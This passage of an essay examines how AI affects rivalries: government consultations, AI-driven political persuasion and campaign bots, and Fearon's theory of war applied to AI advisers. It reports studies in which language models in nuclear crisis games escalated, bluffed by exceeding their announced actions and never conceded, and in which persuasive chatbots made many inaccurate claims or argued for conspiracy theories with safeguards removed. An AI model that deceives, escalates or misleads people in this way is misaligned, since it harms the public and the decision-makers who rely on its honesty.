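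AI tools can considerably cut the work governments do to analyse consultation responses. EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026) reports that, by the British government's own figures, its Consult tool saved £200,000 and 2,418 staff hours over three consultations. In a first trial, a separate tool for consultations on local plans, which set out where a council will allow building, cut analysis time from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes, a saving of almost 99%. Five more planning authorities then tried it and saved around 90%, according to MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), a post on the housing ministry's blog.

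There is good evidence that governments adopt AI tools in response to the surge. Schmitz and colleagues found that they had done so in 21 of 84 cases. RICS, the surveyors' professional body, notes that the Financial Times presented an English trial of a Google planning tool as a counter to AI-written objections. There is much less evidence that AI reading then leads people to write more, as an arms race would require. Schneier and Sanders mention that Brazil's courts adopted AI to sort cases and then received more cases filed with AI, but those cases might have come anyway. People who know that software will condense their letters have less reason to keep them short, but they also have less reason to send the same point repeatedly.

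How much volume matters depends largely on what the software reports. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that agencies use AI to group comments by issue and answer each significant objection once. A campaign would gain nothing from repeating an argument, and a good point would get an answer even if only one person made it. In the library example, the councillors would learn that some residents have no other internet access, whether one letter mentioned it or 150 did. They would not learn how many residents were in that position or how badly they would be affected. They would learn more about this from a survey of library users than from the letters or the summary.

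American agencies are also moving towards using AI at other stages of rulemaking. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) describes agencies' work on tools to sort comments and a reported plan by the Department of Transportation to have Google's Gemini write proposed rules. One model could then draft a rule, another write an objection to it and a third summarise the objection, perhaps without any official reading the full objection.

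### People without lobbyists

Well-funded groups had an advantage in consultations long before AI, because they knew which arguments an agency had to take seriously. Spangher and colleagues found that economic costs were the main concern in 63% of industry comments, and legal questions in 67% of comments from law firms. Agencies have to address both. Individuals' concerns varied much more. About 30% of all comments showed specialist knowledge, compared with about 10% of those from individuals.

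AI could narrow this gap. A nurse may know that a new reporting rule would take an hour out of every shift, but not which clause causes the problem or what to propose instead. An AI can find the clause and suggest different wording. A small charity could use AI to do the same for its members in consultations it never had the staff to answer. In the complaints data, Liang and colleagues found slightly more AI use in areas with fewer graduates (19.9% against 17.4%), which is weak evidence that AI could narrow the gap.

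*Whose Voice Counts?* (Arsenault and Kreps, 2026) asked people to draft public comments with and without AI. The AI made writing easier and raised the comments' quality ratings at every level of education. It did not help people understand the policy, and education remained the best predictor of whether they understood it. Someone could therefore submit an impressive comment in favour of a rule that would harm them.

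AI may also change what commenters say. Spangher and colleagues also had language models comment on 558 real proposals and compared the results with people's comments. Only 18% to 30% of the models' claims matched a claim that a person had made. About 5% of the models' claims opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30% of people's, and few drew on experience. When a model's comment and a real one addressed the same point, for most models the two agreed least often if the real commenter was a labour union. Telling a model to write as a particular kind of commenter did not fix this.

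Some of these models are now old, and a prompt that describes a type of person is a poor substitute for a nurse explaining what happens on her ward. People in other groups also disagreed with the unions more than with most commenters. Still, if thousands of people ask a chatbot for "a comment on this rule" and send whatever it writes, officials may see less opposition than there is. The dispute would then look calmer only because the AI had represented those people badly.

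Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour argue that part of the value of a public comment comes from participating, so even an AI that correctly guessed a citizen's view and filed it would deprive that person of a voice. The objection is weaker when the citizen decides what to say and uses AI to say it clearly, because this can give a voice to someone who would otherwise have stayed silent.

### Effects on decisions

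Specific comments can change rules. Spangher and colleagues found that when an agency changed a clause of its proposal, the final text took wording directly from 11% of the comments they linked to that clause. For clauses the agency added, the figure was 26%. These percentages exclude clauses that agencies left unchanged, and some of the wording may have reached the agency by another route, such as a meeting with a lobbyist. Still, they suggest that one precise sentence can influence a rule more than thousands of general complaints, which gives people a reason to use AI to improve their comments rather than to produce more of them.

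But if everyone's writing improves at once, perhaps nobody gains. In October 2023 the petition website Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI tool that drafts a petition from a short description. Australians got it eleven weeks later, and *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) used the delay to compare how petitions changed in each place. The typical petition grew from 110 words to roughly 164, and petitions became more alike. Independent raters thought the petitions written with access to the tool were better, but those petitions were no more likely to attract ten signatures or a first comment.

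This is close to what the contest model predicts when both sides get the same tool, since a better petition doesn't stand out when the others have improved too. The similarity between petitions may also have put readers off. Easier writing made petitions longer but did not increase their number. Public signatures are also only a step towards an official's decision.

The most disputed case of influence on an actual decision comes from Southern California. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, the regional air pollution regulator, voted on rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The district expected the rules to prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. The board usually receives a handful of comments on an item, but it received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules through CiviClick, a company that sells AI-powered campaign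 software. It rejected the rules seven to five. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, which republishes a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that agency insiders think the emails almost certainly influenced the vote.

The evidence is weaker than that headline implies. The district's staff asked a small sample of the senders whether they had written, and only five replied. Two said they had, and three knew nothing about the emails. That is worrying, but five replies are far too few to estimate how many emails were fake. CiviClick's chief executive says the campaign contacted more than half a million people. If so, real people could plausibly have sent all 20,000 emails, since that would be a response rate of about 4%. It is also unclear what the AI did.

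The board had other reasons to hesitate. The consultant behind the campaign says almost 40 local governments and 100 business and community groups opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. For the rules to pass, two of the seven board members who opposed them would have had to change sides. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that environmental and health advocates have called for an investigation, and CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026) reports that state legislators have too. An investigation could establish how many of the senders knew about their emails, but it would be harder to determine whether genuine emails, forged ones or the threat of a lawsuit decided the vote.

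## Do opposing AI persuaders cancel out in political campaigns?

A campaign that uses AI to talk to more voters could win more votes, and every vote counts, whereas council officials can discount a thousand letters that make the same point. If a rival campaign does the same, the two efforts may cancel out in the election result. They could still change how well informed voters are and how hostile they feel toward the other side.

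Suppose a town is about to vote on a bypass, and each campaign's AI chats with 10,000 of the other side's supporters. If 2% of them switch, each campaign gains 200 votes and loses 200, so the result is the same as if neither had used AI. Each campaign still has a reason to use AI, as the homeowner and the builder did in the contest model. Although the votes cancel out, 20,000 people have heard an argument and 400 have changed their minds, perhaps because of false claims.

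### How far an AI can move a voter

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults chat with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The model argued for a position the researchers had set, and each person rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. The chats lasted nine minutes on average. Averaged across versions of the experiment, people ended up 9.4 points closer to the AI's position than people who had no such conversation. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of chatting with GPT-4o remained.

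A conversation with a model moved people 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message by the same model. Telling the model to offer facts and evidence worked better than other approaches. It moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than that plain instruction. Giving the model personal information about the listener added less than half a point, which should reassure anyone who fears that campaigns will use AI to find each voter's weaknesses.

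Opinions about candidates can be harder to change. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Each participant talked with an AI randomly assigned to argue for one of the two leading candidates. More than 2,000 Americans took part, for about six minutes each. The AI that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, while the effects in Canada and Poland were about 10 points (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). Lin and colleagues note that video advertisements usually have smaller effects. About a third of the effect lasted a month, and a candidate's opponents moved more than the candidate's supporters (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*).

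The 3.9-point shift measures how participants felt about a candidate, not how many changed their vote. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that participants warmed to the candidate they had opposed but seldom changed whom they planned to vote for. For example, a Trump voter who dislikes Harris less than before can still vote for Trump.

Opinions are also a poor guide to what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), AI models tried to persuade people to sign one of eight real British petitions, and researchers counted only those who completed every step. The models increased signing, but their effect on opinions did not predict their effect on signatures.

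### Who gains when both campaigns have AI

An AI could change an election most easily if only one side had it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted views by 4.6 points more than that. In a later experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

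The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Campaign text messages are short, so a texting bot may lose much of its advantage over a champion debater. But very few campaigns have a champion debater, and a campaign can run thousands of copies of the bot.

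Rivals may find it fairly easy to match each other. In the 2025 experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues paired a small open model, of a kind that can run on a laptop, with a second model that picked the most persuasive of at least twelve possible replies. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. A tenfold increase in computing power, by comparison, added about 1.6 points. A campaign with a modest budget could therefore keep up, although a wealthy one with its own training methods might still get ahead.

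AI has also cut the cost of persuasion less than it has cut the cost of writing a letter. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) describes two survey experiments in which persuading one voter cost an estimated $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods. The same budget would therefore persuade 1.3 to 2.1 times as many voters. Traditional methods were also still easier to use on a large scale, probably because a campaign can generate arguments for almost nothing but still has to find people who will listen.

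Before the U.S. midterm elections of November 2026, companies trained bots to sound like particular candidates and text with thousands of voters at once, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). The bots also recorded what each voter wanted, which helped campaigns plan later messages. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that campaigns were experimenting with AI texting to hear from more voters, and sometimes to persuade them.

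The head of Akillion, which sells such bots, told NPR that the aim was to put "the microphone back in the hand of the voter". Others in the texting business told NPR that political texts are limited and annoying, and that AI won't improve them. These opinions come from people with something to sell and aren't measurements of votes.

It is also unclear how often opposing candidates both had AI. Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) quotes a Washington Post finding that 39 congressional candidates reported paying for an OpenAI subscription. That is a small share of the candidates for 435 House seats and a third of the Senate. The true number of users is probably much higher, since candidates might not report a consultant's subscription or an employee's free account, but some of the 39 may have used ChatGPT only to draft press releases. The count also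 doesn't show how many of them faced an opponent who had AI. The article adds that leading AI companies limit what campaigns may do with their models, so a campaign that respects the limits could face one that ignores them.

### Why rivalry might bring out the truth

Even if the effects on votes cancel out, voters might learn something from hearing the argument. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, study persuaders who can withhold facts but can't lie, because the listener can verify whatever they disclose. A sceptical listener may not need a second persuader. If the bypass campaign publishes the time savings but not the cost, a sceptical voter who knows it has an estimate will assume the cost is as high as it could be. The campaign then does better to publish any lower estimate, so it has reason to stay silent only if the estimate is that high.

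Few voters reason this way, and many don't know which figures exist. Milgrom and Roberts find that rivalry between persuaders does not generally make up for a listener's lack of sophistication, but it can if the persuaders' interests are sufficiently opposed. The bypass's opponents have a reason to publish whatever its supporters leave out, so a voter who simply reads both leaflets learns both the savings and the cost.

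*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) extends the argument to persuaders who choose what to find out. Say a voter thinks there is a 30% chance that the bypass will reduce traffic, and will vote for it at 50% or above. Supporters could commission a study that always comes out favourable if the bypass would work, and in three out of seven cases if it wouldn't. The study would then be favourable 60% of the time. A favourable result raises the voter's estimate to exactly 50%, so the supporters win this vote 60% of the time, even though the voter understands how the study works.

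Now suppose the opponents commission a more accurate study whenever the first is favourable. Half the time it shows that the bypass would fail, so the supporters win only 30% of the time, which is how often the bypass would work. The supporters can't undo this, because a persuader can add information but can't remove what the other side has revealed. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that the persuaders reveal all the information when one side's gain is the other's loss, provided that their payoffs change sharply enough with the listener's beliefs. A yes-or-no vote fits these conditions well.

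The result depends on each side being able to supply whatever information is missing. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in an article with the same title, find that competition can increase or reduce the information revealed, depending on what each persuader can supply. If only the council has the traffic data, its opponents can't commission a better study. AI might help by making research cheaper for the poorer campaign. But neither campaign has a reason to mention a fact that embarrasses both equally, such as a funding gap in both their budgets.

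In a laboratory study, *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye (2021) found that two competing persuaders revealed more in total than one did, but not everything, and less than theory predicts.

### Which of these conditions a campaign meets

The theory rules out lying, but AI persuaders make many false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues checked more than 466,000 claims from their 2025 experiment and found that the more persuasive set-ups tended to be less accurate. An average conversation contained 5.6 checkable claims, 16% of them inaccurate. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved people by an estimated 15.9 points. Its conversations averaged 22.1 checkable claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate, so a voter would hear six or seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in the average conversation.

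When the researchers told one model to make up information, its accuracy fell slightly but it became no more persuasive, so the false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. The number of claims did that, and the errors seem to have been a by-product. A campaign manager who only wanted the bot to offer lots of evidence could therefore spread falsehoods without intending to.

The errors may also be more common on one side. Lin and colleagues found that AI models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, according to Nature Asia (2025). The researchers had told the models to be truthful, so two campaigns could give the same model the same instruction and still mislead voters to different degrees.

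Even accurate claims can mislead by leaving things out, as AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) notes. Rival campaigns are supposed to correct such omissions, but they can only answer claims they know about. A campaign's staff can watch a rival's television advertisement and reply the same evening. If a bot privately tells a shopkeeper that a bypass will close the high street for two years, the other campaign may never hear of it.

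Voters are also unlikely to hear both sides. Lin and colleagues paired each participant with only one candidate's AI, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people will hold long political conversations outside paid research. Someone who supports the bypass may answer the texts that support it and delete the others. Cheap AI supplies more arguments for every position, but voters have no more time to read them. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, Argyle argues that persuasion serves democracy only if people have access to reliable information about many positions.

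Competition could even push voters apart. *Media Competition and Social Disagreement* (Perego and Yuksel, 2021) models news outlets that compete for readers who each choose one source. With more competition, outlets specialise in the issues that divide their readers and say less about questions that matter to everyone. With a construction project, for example, a shopkeeper might learn about its effect on passing trade and a commuter about its effect on journey times, while neither learns whether the builder is competent. Each knows more about their own concern, but they disagree more, and in a large enough society everyone ends up worse off. The outlets in this model want profits and don't care who wins, so the model fits general chatbots that voters choose better than it fits campaign bots. Perego and Yuksel note that competition has better effects in most models of partisan outlets.

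The last condition, a sceptical audience, partly holds. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a warning that the chatbot was meant to persuade reduced the chatbot's effect on all 60 policy issues tested, by at least two points on each, while a plain label did little. But the AI in Lin and colleagues' experiments shifted participants' views even though, as Nature Asia points out, they knew it would try to persuade them. General distrust of chatbots is also cruder than the scepticism in Milgrom and Roberts' theory, because voters who discount everything a chatbot writes are harder to inform as well as harder to mislead.

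### What people believe after hearing both sides

The closest test of the theory comes from an experiment on COVID-19. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on the disease, to judge whether scientific claims were true. In some sessions two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers, and in others a single copy argued for an answer chosen at random. Combining their figures for the single adviser gives this comparison:

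| Who argued | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI, for the true answer | 62% | 84% |
| One AI, for the false answer | 61% | 37% |
| Two AIs, one on each side | 63% | 70% |

The two AIs partly cancelled each other out, but the one arguing for the truth kept an advantage. People who heard both did worse than those who heard only the true side, and much better than those who heard only the false side. If nobody knows in advance which side is right, hearing both is clearly better than hearing one at random, which left accuracy at about 60%. Sceptics and others both improved by about seven points.

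The conditions favoured the truth because both AIs had scientific sources to cite, participants had to follow three rounds of argument, and each claim had a correct answer. A researcher cannot look up whether a bypass is worth the money, so the truth is less of an advantage in an election.

People can also hear the two sides one after the other. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. In the first of four experiments, which used GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6. Fact-checking suggested that about nine in ten of these theories were false, so being right gave the AI little or no advantage on average.

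The people who had heard the case for the theory then talked to an AI that corrected the false claims. Their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points and ended below where it had started. This is encouraging, but the correction had two advantages that a rival campaign's would lack. The researchers themselves told participants that the first AI had misled them, whereas a voter who heard this from the other candidate would have good reason to doubt it. The correction also came last, so the first AI had no chance to respond.

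Instructing the model to use only accurate arguments also helped. With ordinary GPT-4o, this cut the rise in belief in conspiracy theories from 11.9 points to about 4.6, while arguments against the theories worked roughly as well as before. One newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories. But a campaign writes its own bot's instructions and could leave this one out, and a model shouldn't refuse to argue for a bypass or a tax cut.

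Human persuaders may also have a restraint that AI lacks. In the factual quizzes of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), persuaders did better with true claims than with false ones, but this advantage was smaller for AI than for people, who did worst when they had to argue for something they knew to be false. A volunteer who doesn't believe the campaign's figures may argue half-heartedly, but a bot won't. True claims had an advantage in conversation but not when the listener received only a hint, so a real exchange is probably better for voters than a slogan.

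AI conversations can also weaken false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people why they believed a conspiracy theory and had an AI respond to those reasons. Belief fell substantially and stayed lower. *Just the Facts* (2026) repeated the experiment in several forms, and belief typically fell by 10 to 13 points. When the AI argued without facts, belief fell by only 3.8 points. The effect therefore comes mostly from evidence, which a political campaign could also use to correct a rival's false claims.

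However, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) found that AI conversations corrected beliefs but didn't give people a lasting ability to judge new claims on their own. A voter who had one false claim about the bypass corrected in March would need help again with a different one in April.

### Hostility between the camps

In several experiments, talking to an AI made people less hostile. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,069 Democrats and Republicans spent five minutes with a chatbot. Some talked to a bot that played a typical member of the other party, and tried to learn how that party thinks about immigration. The rest debated whether cats or dogs are better. Those who had talked to the simulated partisan showed less animosity afterwards.

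Arguing with an AI can have a similar effect. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) compared people who defended their own view against an AI with people who wrote an essay alone. The first group felt less hostile toward the other side, by about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people vary), and their opinions became more moderate. In another version, people argued against their own view while the AI argued for it. They understood their opponents' thinking less well than people who did the exercise alone, perhaps because hearing an eloquent case for what they already believed discouraged them from reconsidering.

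So it matters whom a campaign's bot talks to. If it talks mostly to the other side's supporters, it might leave them a little less hostile even if it doesn't win their votes. If it talks mostly to the campaign's own supporters, to get them to vote or give money, it resembles the AI that argued for what people already believed.

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) describes a test of chatbots that played a member of the participant's own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with the participant. Polarization fell when the bot did something unexpected, such as agreeing as a member of the other party or disagreeing as a member of the participant's own. A campaign's bot would normally do what people expect, praising its own supporters' views and disputing everyone else's.

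None of these bots was being used to win an election, so there was no reason for them to attack a candidate's character. Campaign bots may also avoid such attacks, at least with undecided voters and opponents, because Lin and colleagues found that arguments about policy persuaded people more than arguments about a candidate's character. But campaigns also want their own supporters to vote, donate and volunteer, and the petition experiment suggests that what changes people's opinions may not be what gets them to act. If anger is better at getting people to act, campaigns will have a reason to use angry bots with supporters and calm, factual ones with opponents.

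## Would AI advisers make rivalry between states more dangerous?

Rival campaigns usually accept an election count, but states in a dispute often have no such procedure for settling it, and no court can force them to obey a ruling, so either can resort to war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states ever go to war. War kills people and uses up money on both sides, so two governments that could foresee the outcome would do better to agree on it beforehand.

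Fearon sets aside explanations of war that depend on leaders being irrational or leaving others to suffer the harm. His remaining explanations apply to governments that pursue their interests sensibly, so we can use them to examine what loyal and competent AI advisers would change.

### Deals that both states prefer to war

Suppose a mainland state and an island state both claim a gas field worth $100 billion. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would cost each of them $20 billion. Fighting is therefore worth $30 billion to either state, and both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than that. If p is the mainland's chance of winning, and the costs are shares of the prize, the mainland's share can be anywhere between

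p − the mainland's cost and p + the island's cost

Here that means between $30 billion and $70 billion. Fearon notes that economists analyse lawsuit settlements in the same way. Some deal always exists if war costs both sides something, neither government likes gambling for its own sake, and the states can divide the prize. But the states may not see it if both are optimistic about winning.

| Cost of war to each state | Each state's estimate of its own chance | Least each will accept | Possible shares for the mainland |
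|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 50% | $30 billion | $30–70 billion |
| $20 billion | 60% | $40 billion | $40–60 billion |
| $5 billion | 50% | $45 billion | $45–55 billion |
| $5 billion | 60% | $55 billion | None |

Reducing the losses from war can leave two optimistic sides without a deal, just as cheaper trials can. AI could reduce those losses if, for example, uncrewed ships replaced crewed ones. It could also make war more destructive, which would widen the range of deals that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon adds that weapons that make total victory or total defeat more likely may discourage war, since few governments want to gamble with their survival.

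Only the losses that a leader counts affect the decision to go to war. A president who loses drones instead of soldiers may face little anger at home, even if the war ruins everyone living near the gas field. Fearon leaves such leaders out of the model but thinks they are very important in practice. An AI adviser loyal to the president would presumably count losses as the president does.

### Better intelligence and the incentive to bluff

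AI analysis could reduce mutual optimism. Two general staffs with the same facts may reach different conclusions because war is complicated, and better analysis should bring their estimates closer together. But governments also have private information, such as the quality of their troops or how long their people would tolerate a war.

Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had far better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much its own army had improved. Japan had repeatedly offered compromises, but Russia refused them because it didn't believe Japan would dare to attack.

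Japan couldn't correct this mistake by talking. Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia stop it. A brilliant AI analyst working only for Japan would have left the disagreement in place, but one working for Russia might have reduced it if it could have found out what Japan was hiding.

A government may also be unsure how much its rival is willing to suffer. Suppose the mainland can seize part of the gas field and leave the island to accept the loss or fight. A war would cost the island either $10 billion or $30 billion, and the mainland thinks these are equally likely. The island will accept losing $60 billion worth of gas in either case, but it will accept losing $80 billion worth only if a war would cost it $30 billion.

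The mainland can seize $60 billion worth safely, or seize $80 billion worth with a 50% chance of war. If war would cost the mainland $20 billion, the larger seizure is worth $55 billion on average, so it chooses the smaller one. If AI cuts the cost of war to $5 billion, the larger seizure is worth $62.5 billion on average, and the mainland chooses it instead.

If the mainland's AI could discover what a war would really cost the island, the mainland would take exactly as much as the island would tolerate, and there would be no war. But an island with high costs would lose more of its gas. That island therefore has a reason to hide its costs or pretend they are low, and its own AI could help it do so.

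This is why warnings often fail. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect, because German leaders knew Russia would have given the same warning even if it were bluffing. Three days earlier, Germany's secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

A signal is more convincing if it requires a sacrifice that a bluffing state might not make. States mobilise troops, build weapons or sign alliances, but some of these steps themselves increase the risk of war. If AI makes a show of force cheap, it may also make it less convincing, as Hoffman expects of lawyers' letters. The island would learn less about the mainland's resolve from a fleet of inexpensive drones off the coast than from 20,000 soldiers. The mainland might then have to do something more dangerous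 to convince the island.

AI could also make military strength harder to judge. Analysts can count tanks in satellite images, but they can't tell from those images how good a targeting model is. Fearon notes that a rising state may seek a war to show that it is stronger than others realise. That temptation would be greater if the state's strength were mostly in software.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

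Even governments that agree about their chances may fight if one of them can't be trusted to keep a deal later. Suppose the gas field produces $100 billion a year for two years, and whoever wins a war takes everything from then on. The island would win 80% of the time this year but only 30% next year, because the mainland is about to deploy new weapons. A war still costs each side $20 billion.

If the island attacks now, it expects 80% of $200 billion, minus $20 billion, which is $140 billion. If it waits, it can expect at most $110 billion. The mainland can offer it at most all of this year's gas, worth $100 billion, and next year will be strong enough to leave the island only $10 billion. The mainland would promise more next year to avoid an attack, but nothing would force it to keep that promise once it had its new weapons.

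If the island's chance had fallen only to 70%, waiting could have been worth $150 billion and the states could have kept the peace. Sudden shifts in power are therefore more dangerous than slow ones. If AI lets one state pull ahead within a year or two, its rivals may have good reason to attack first. Accurate forecasts don't solve this problem and could make it worse, because the island attacks only if it sees the decline coming, and a loyal adviser would warn it.

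AI monitoring would help with some promises, but not with the mainland's promise to share its gas next year, because a stronger mainland could break it openly. Fearon points out, however, that a rising state may gain by limiting its own strength if this prevents an attack. The mainland could promise not to deploy the new weapons, and an AI that examined satellite images and factory records might detect cheating while the island was still strong enough to respond. Detection would be harder if the new weapon were an AI model running in an ordinary data centre.

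A first-strike advantage creates a similar problem. If either state would win 75% of the time by attacking first, a surprise attack is worth $55 billion to each after the costs of war, and no division of $100 billion gives both that much. At 65%, the attack is worth $45 billion, and a narrow range of deals would still satisfy both. Fearon doubts that this problem often causes war on its own, because the powers of 1914 had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. That precedent is less reassuring when the technology changes every few months.

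Fearon's last explanation, which he finds less convincing, is that some things can't be divided. States can usually add money or concessions on other issues, as when the United States bought Alaska and Louisiana. They could also draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done for construction contracts. AI might suggest trades that diplomats had missed, but Fearon thinks domestic politics is the more common obstacle. In 1870, for example, nobody would have proposed that two princes take turns as king of Spain. Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. Two states could toss a coin for a holy site, but the loser could refuse to accept the result.

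These explanations identify dangers but don't predict particular wars. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why one crisis led to war and another didn't is like explaining why a coin came up heads. AI could make war more likely on average even if no one could show that it caused a particular war.

### When both sides have very capable AI

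Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* applies Fearon's explanations to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at least equal to a person's. Such systems might avoid some wars that human governments can't. Each could have a copy of itself inspect the other side's secrets and report back only what was needed to reach a bargain. In 1904, a copy of a Russian system might have told Russia that Japan had an even chance of winning, without revealing Japan's plan of attack.

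Clifton gives several reasons why this might fail. Systems that can start a destructive conflict may arrive before systems that can prove anything about their intentions. A state that paused to build a more transparent AI might fall dangerously behind. And a country's willingness to fight may depend on so many things that nobody could summarise it in a form the other side could check.

Honesty also doesn't stop states from committing to incompatible demands. Suppose the mainland commits to fight unless it gets at least $60 billion, hoping the island will give way, and the island does the same at the same time. Each may have made a reasonable guess about the other, but together they have demanded $120 billion of a $100 billion prize. AI that makes commitments more credible makes such a deadlock harder to escape. Clifton suggests that each side could add a condition in advance, such as "if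 our demands are incompatible, we will bargain again under different rules".

Small improvements in credibility may be harmful. If AI made threats somewhat more believable, governments might make more of them and have to carry some out, even if perfectly credible commitments would have prevented the conflict.

These arguments concern AI that can act on its own. A minister can ignore an adviser, and an adviser that understood the danger of clashing demands could warn against making them. But the causes of conflict that Clifton describes don't depend on AI being disobedient, and a loyal system may adopt its government's worst motives. If a government would accept losses in order to hurt its rival, its adviser will treat war as less harmful than it is.

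### Crisis games with language models

In an early study from 2024 of how language models behave in simulated crises, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues gave each of five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, control of eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. The countries chose from 27 actions, scored from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that every model in the study escalated early on and was prone to arms races, and that none de-escalated over the course of a game.

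Those models are obsolete, but newer ones escalated too. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players announced an intention and chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement, and each player saw the other's move only after choosing its own.

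At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of games. When one side made a nuclear move, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting position, which made up 7% of their choices.

The models also bluffed, as Fearon's theory would predict. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but it usually went further than it had announced once nuclear weapons were involved. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four that it played against other models. With a deadline, it escalated much further and won six of eight.

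A government that chose its adviser based on this record would pick an aggressive one, or put a restrained one under time pressure. Clifton describes a similar danger in training, where rewarding AI systems for beating each other may favour systems that are willing to harm an opponent even when this also harms them.

### How much depends on the rules

However, Payne's rules reward escalation. On each turn, the side that escalates more gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead ends the game. Casualties aren't part of the victory conditions. A model that backed down would usually lose territory and get nothing in return, whereas a real government might avoid a war or win some trust. The models may have made no concessions mainly because they understood how to win.

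Some of the most alarming results also came from an accident rule, which gave nuclear actions a 5–15% chance of becoming more extreme than the player had chosen. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases the rule escalated a less extreme action that GPT-5.2 had chosen. Accidents can happen in a real crisis too, but these two don't show that GPT-5.2 was willing to start an all-out nuclear war.

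The deadlines came with different crises, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. There were only 21 games, so many of the comparisons rest on a few cases. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played one game for 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon, while two copies of Claude finished another in seven turns after an early nuclear escalation. The two pairs were playing different scenarios, so the contrast may not be due to a difference between the models.

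*An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), also by Payne, used a different format and found almost the opposite. Models faced geopolitical choices between negotiating, matching a rival and escalating, and they escalated once in more than 700 decisions. They took more risks when a scenario presented the options as losses, which may be related to what GPT-5.2 did when it faced defeat at a deadline. But together, the two studies don't support a general claim that language models are warlike.

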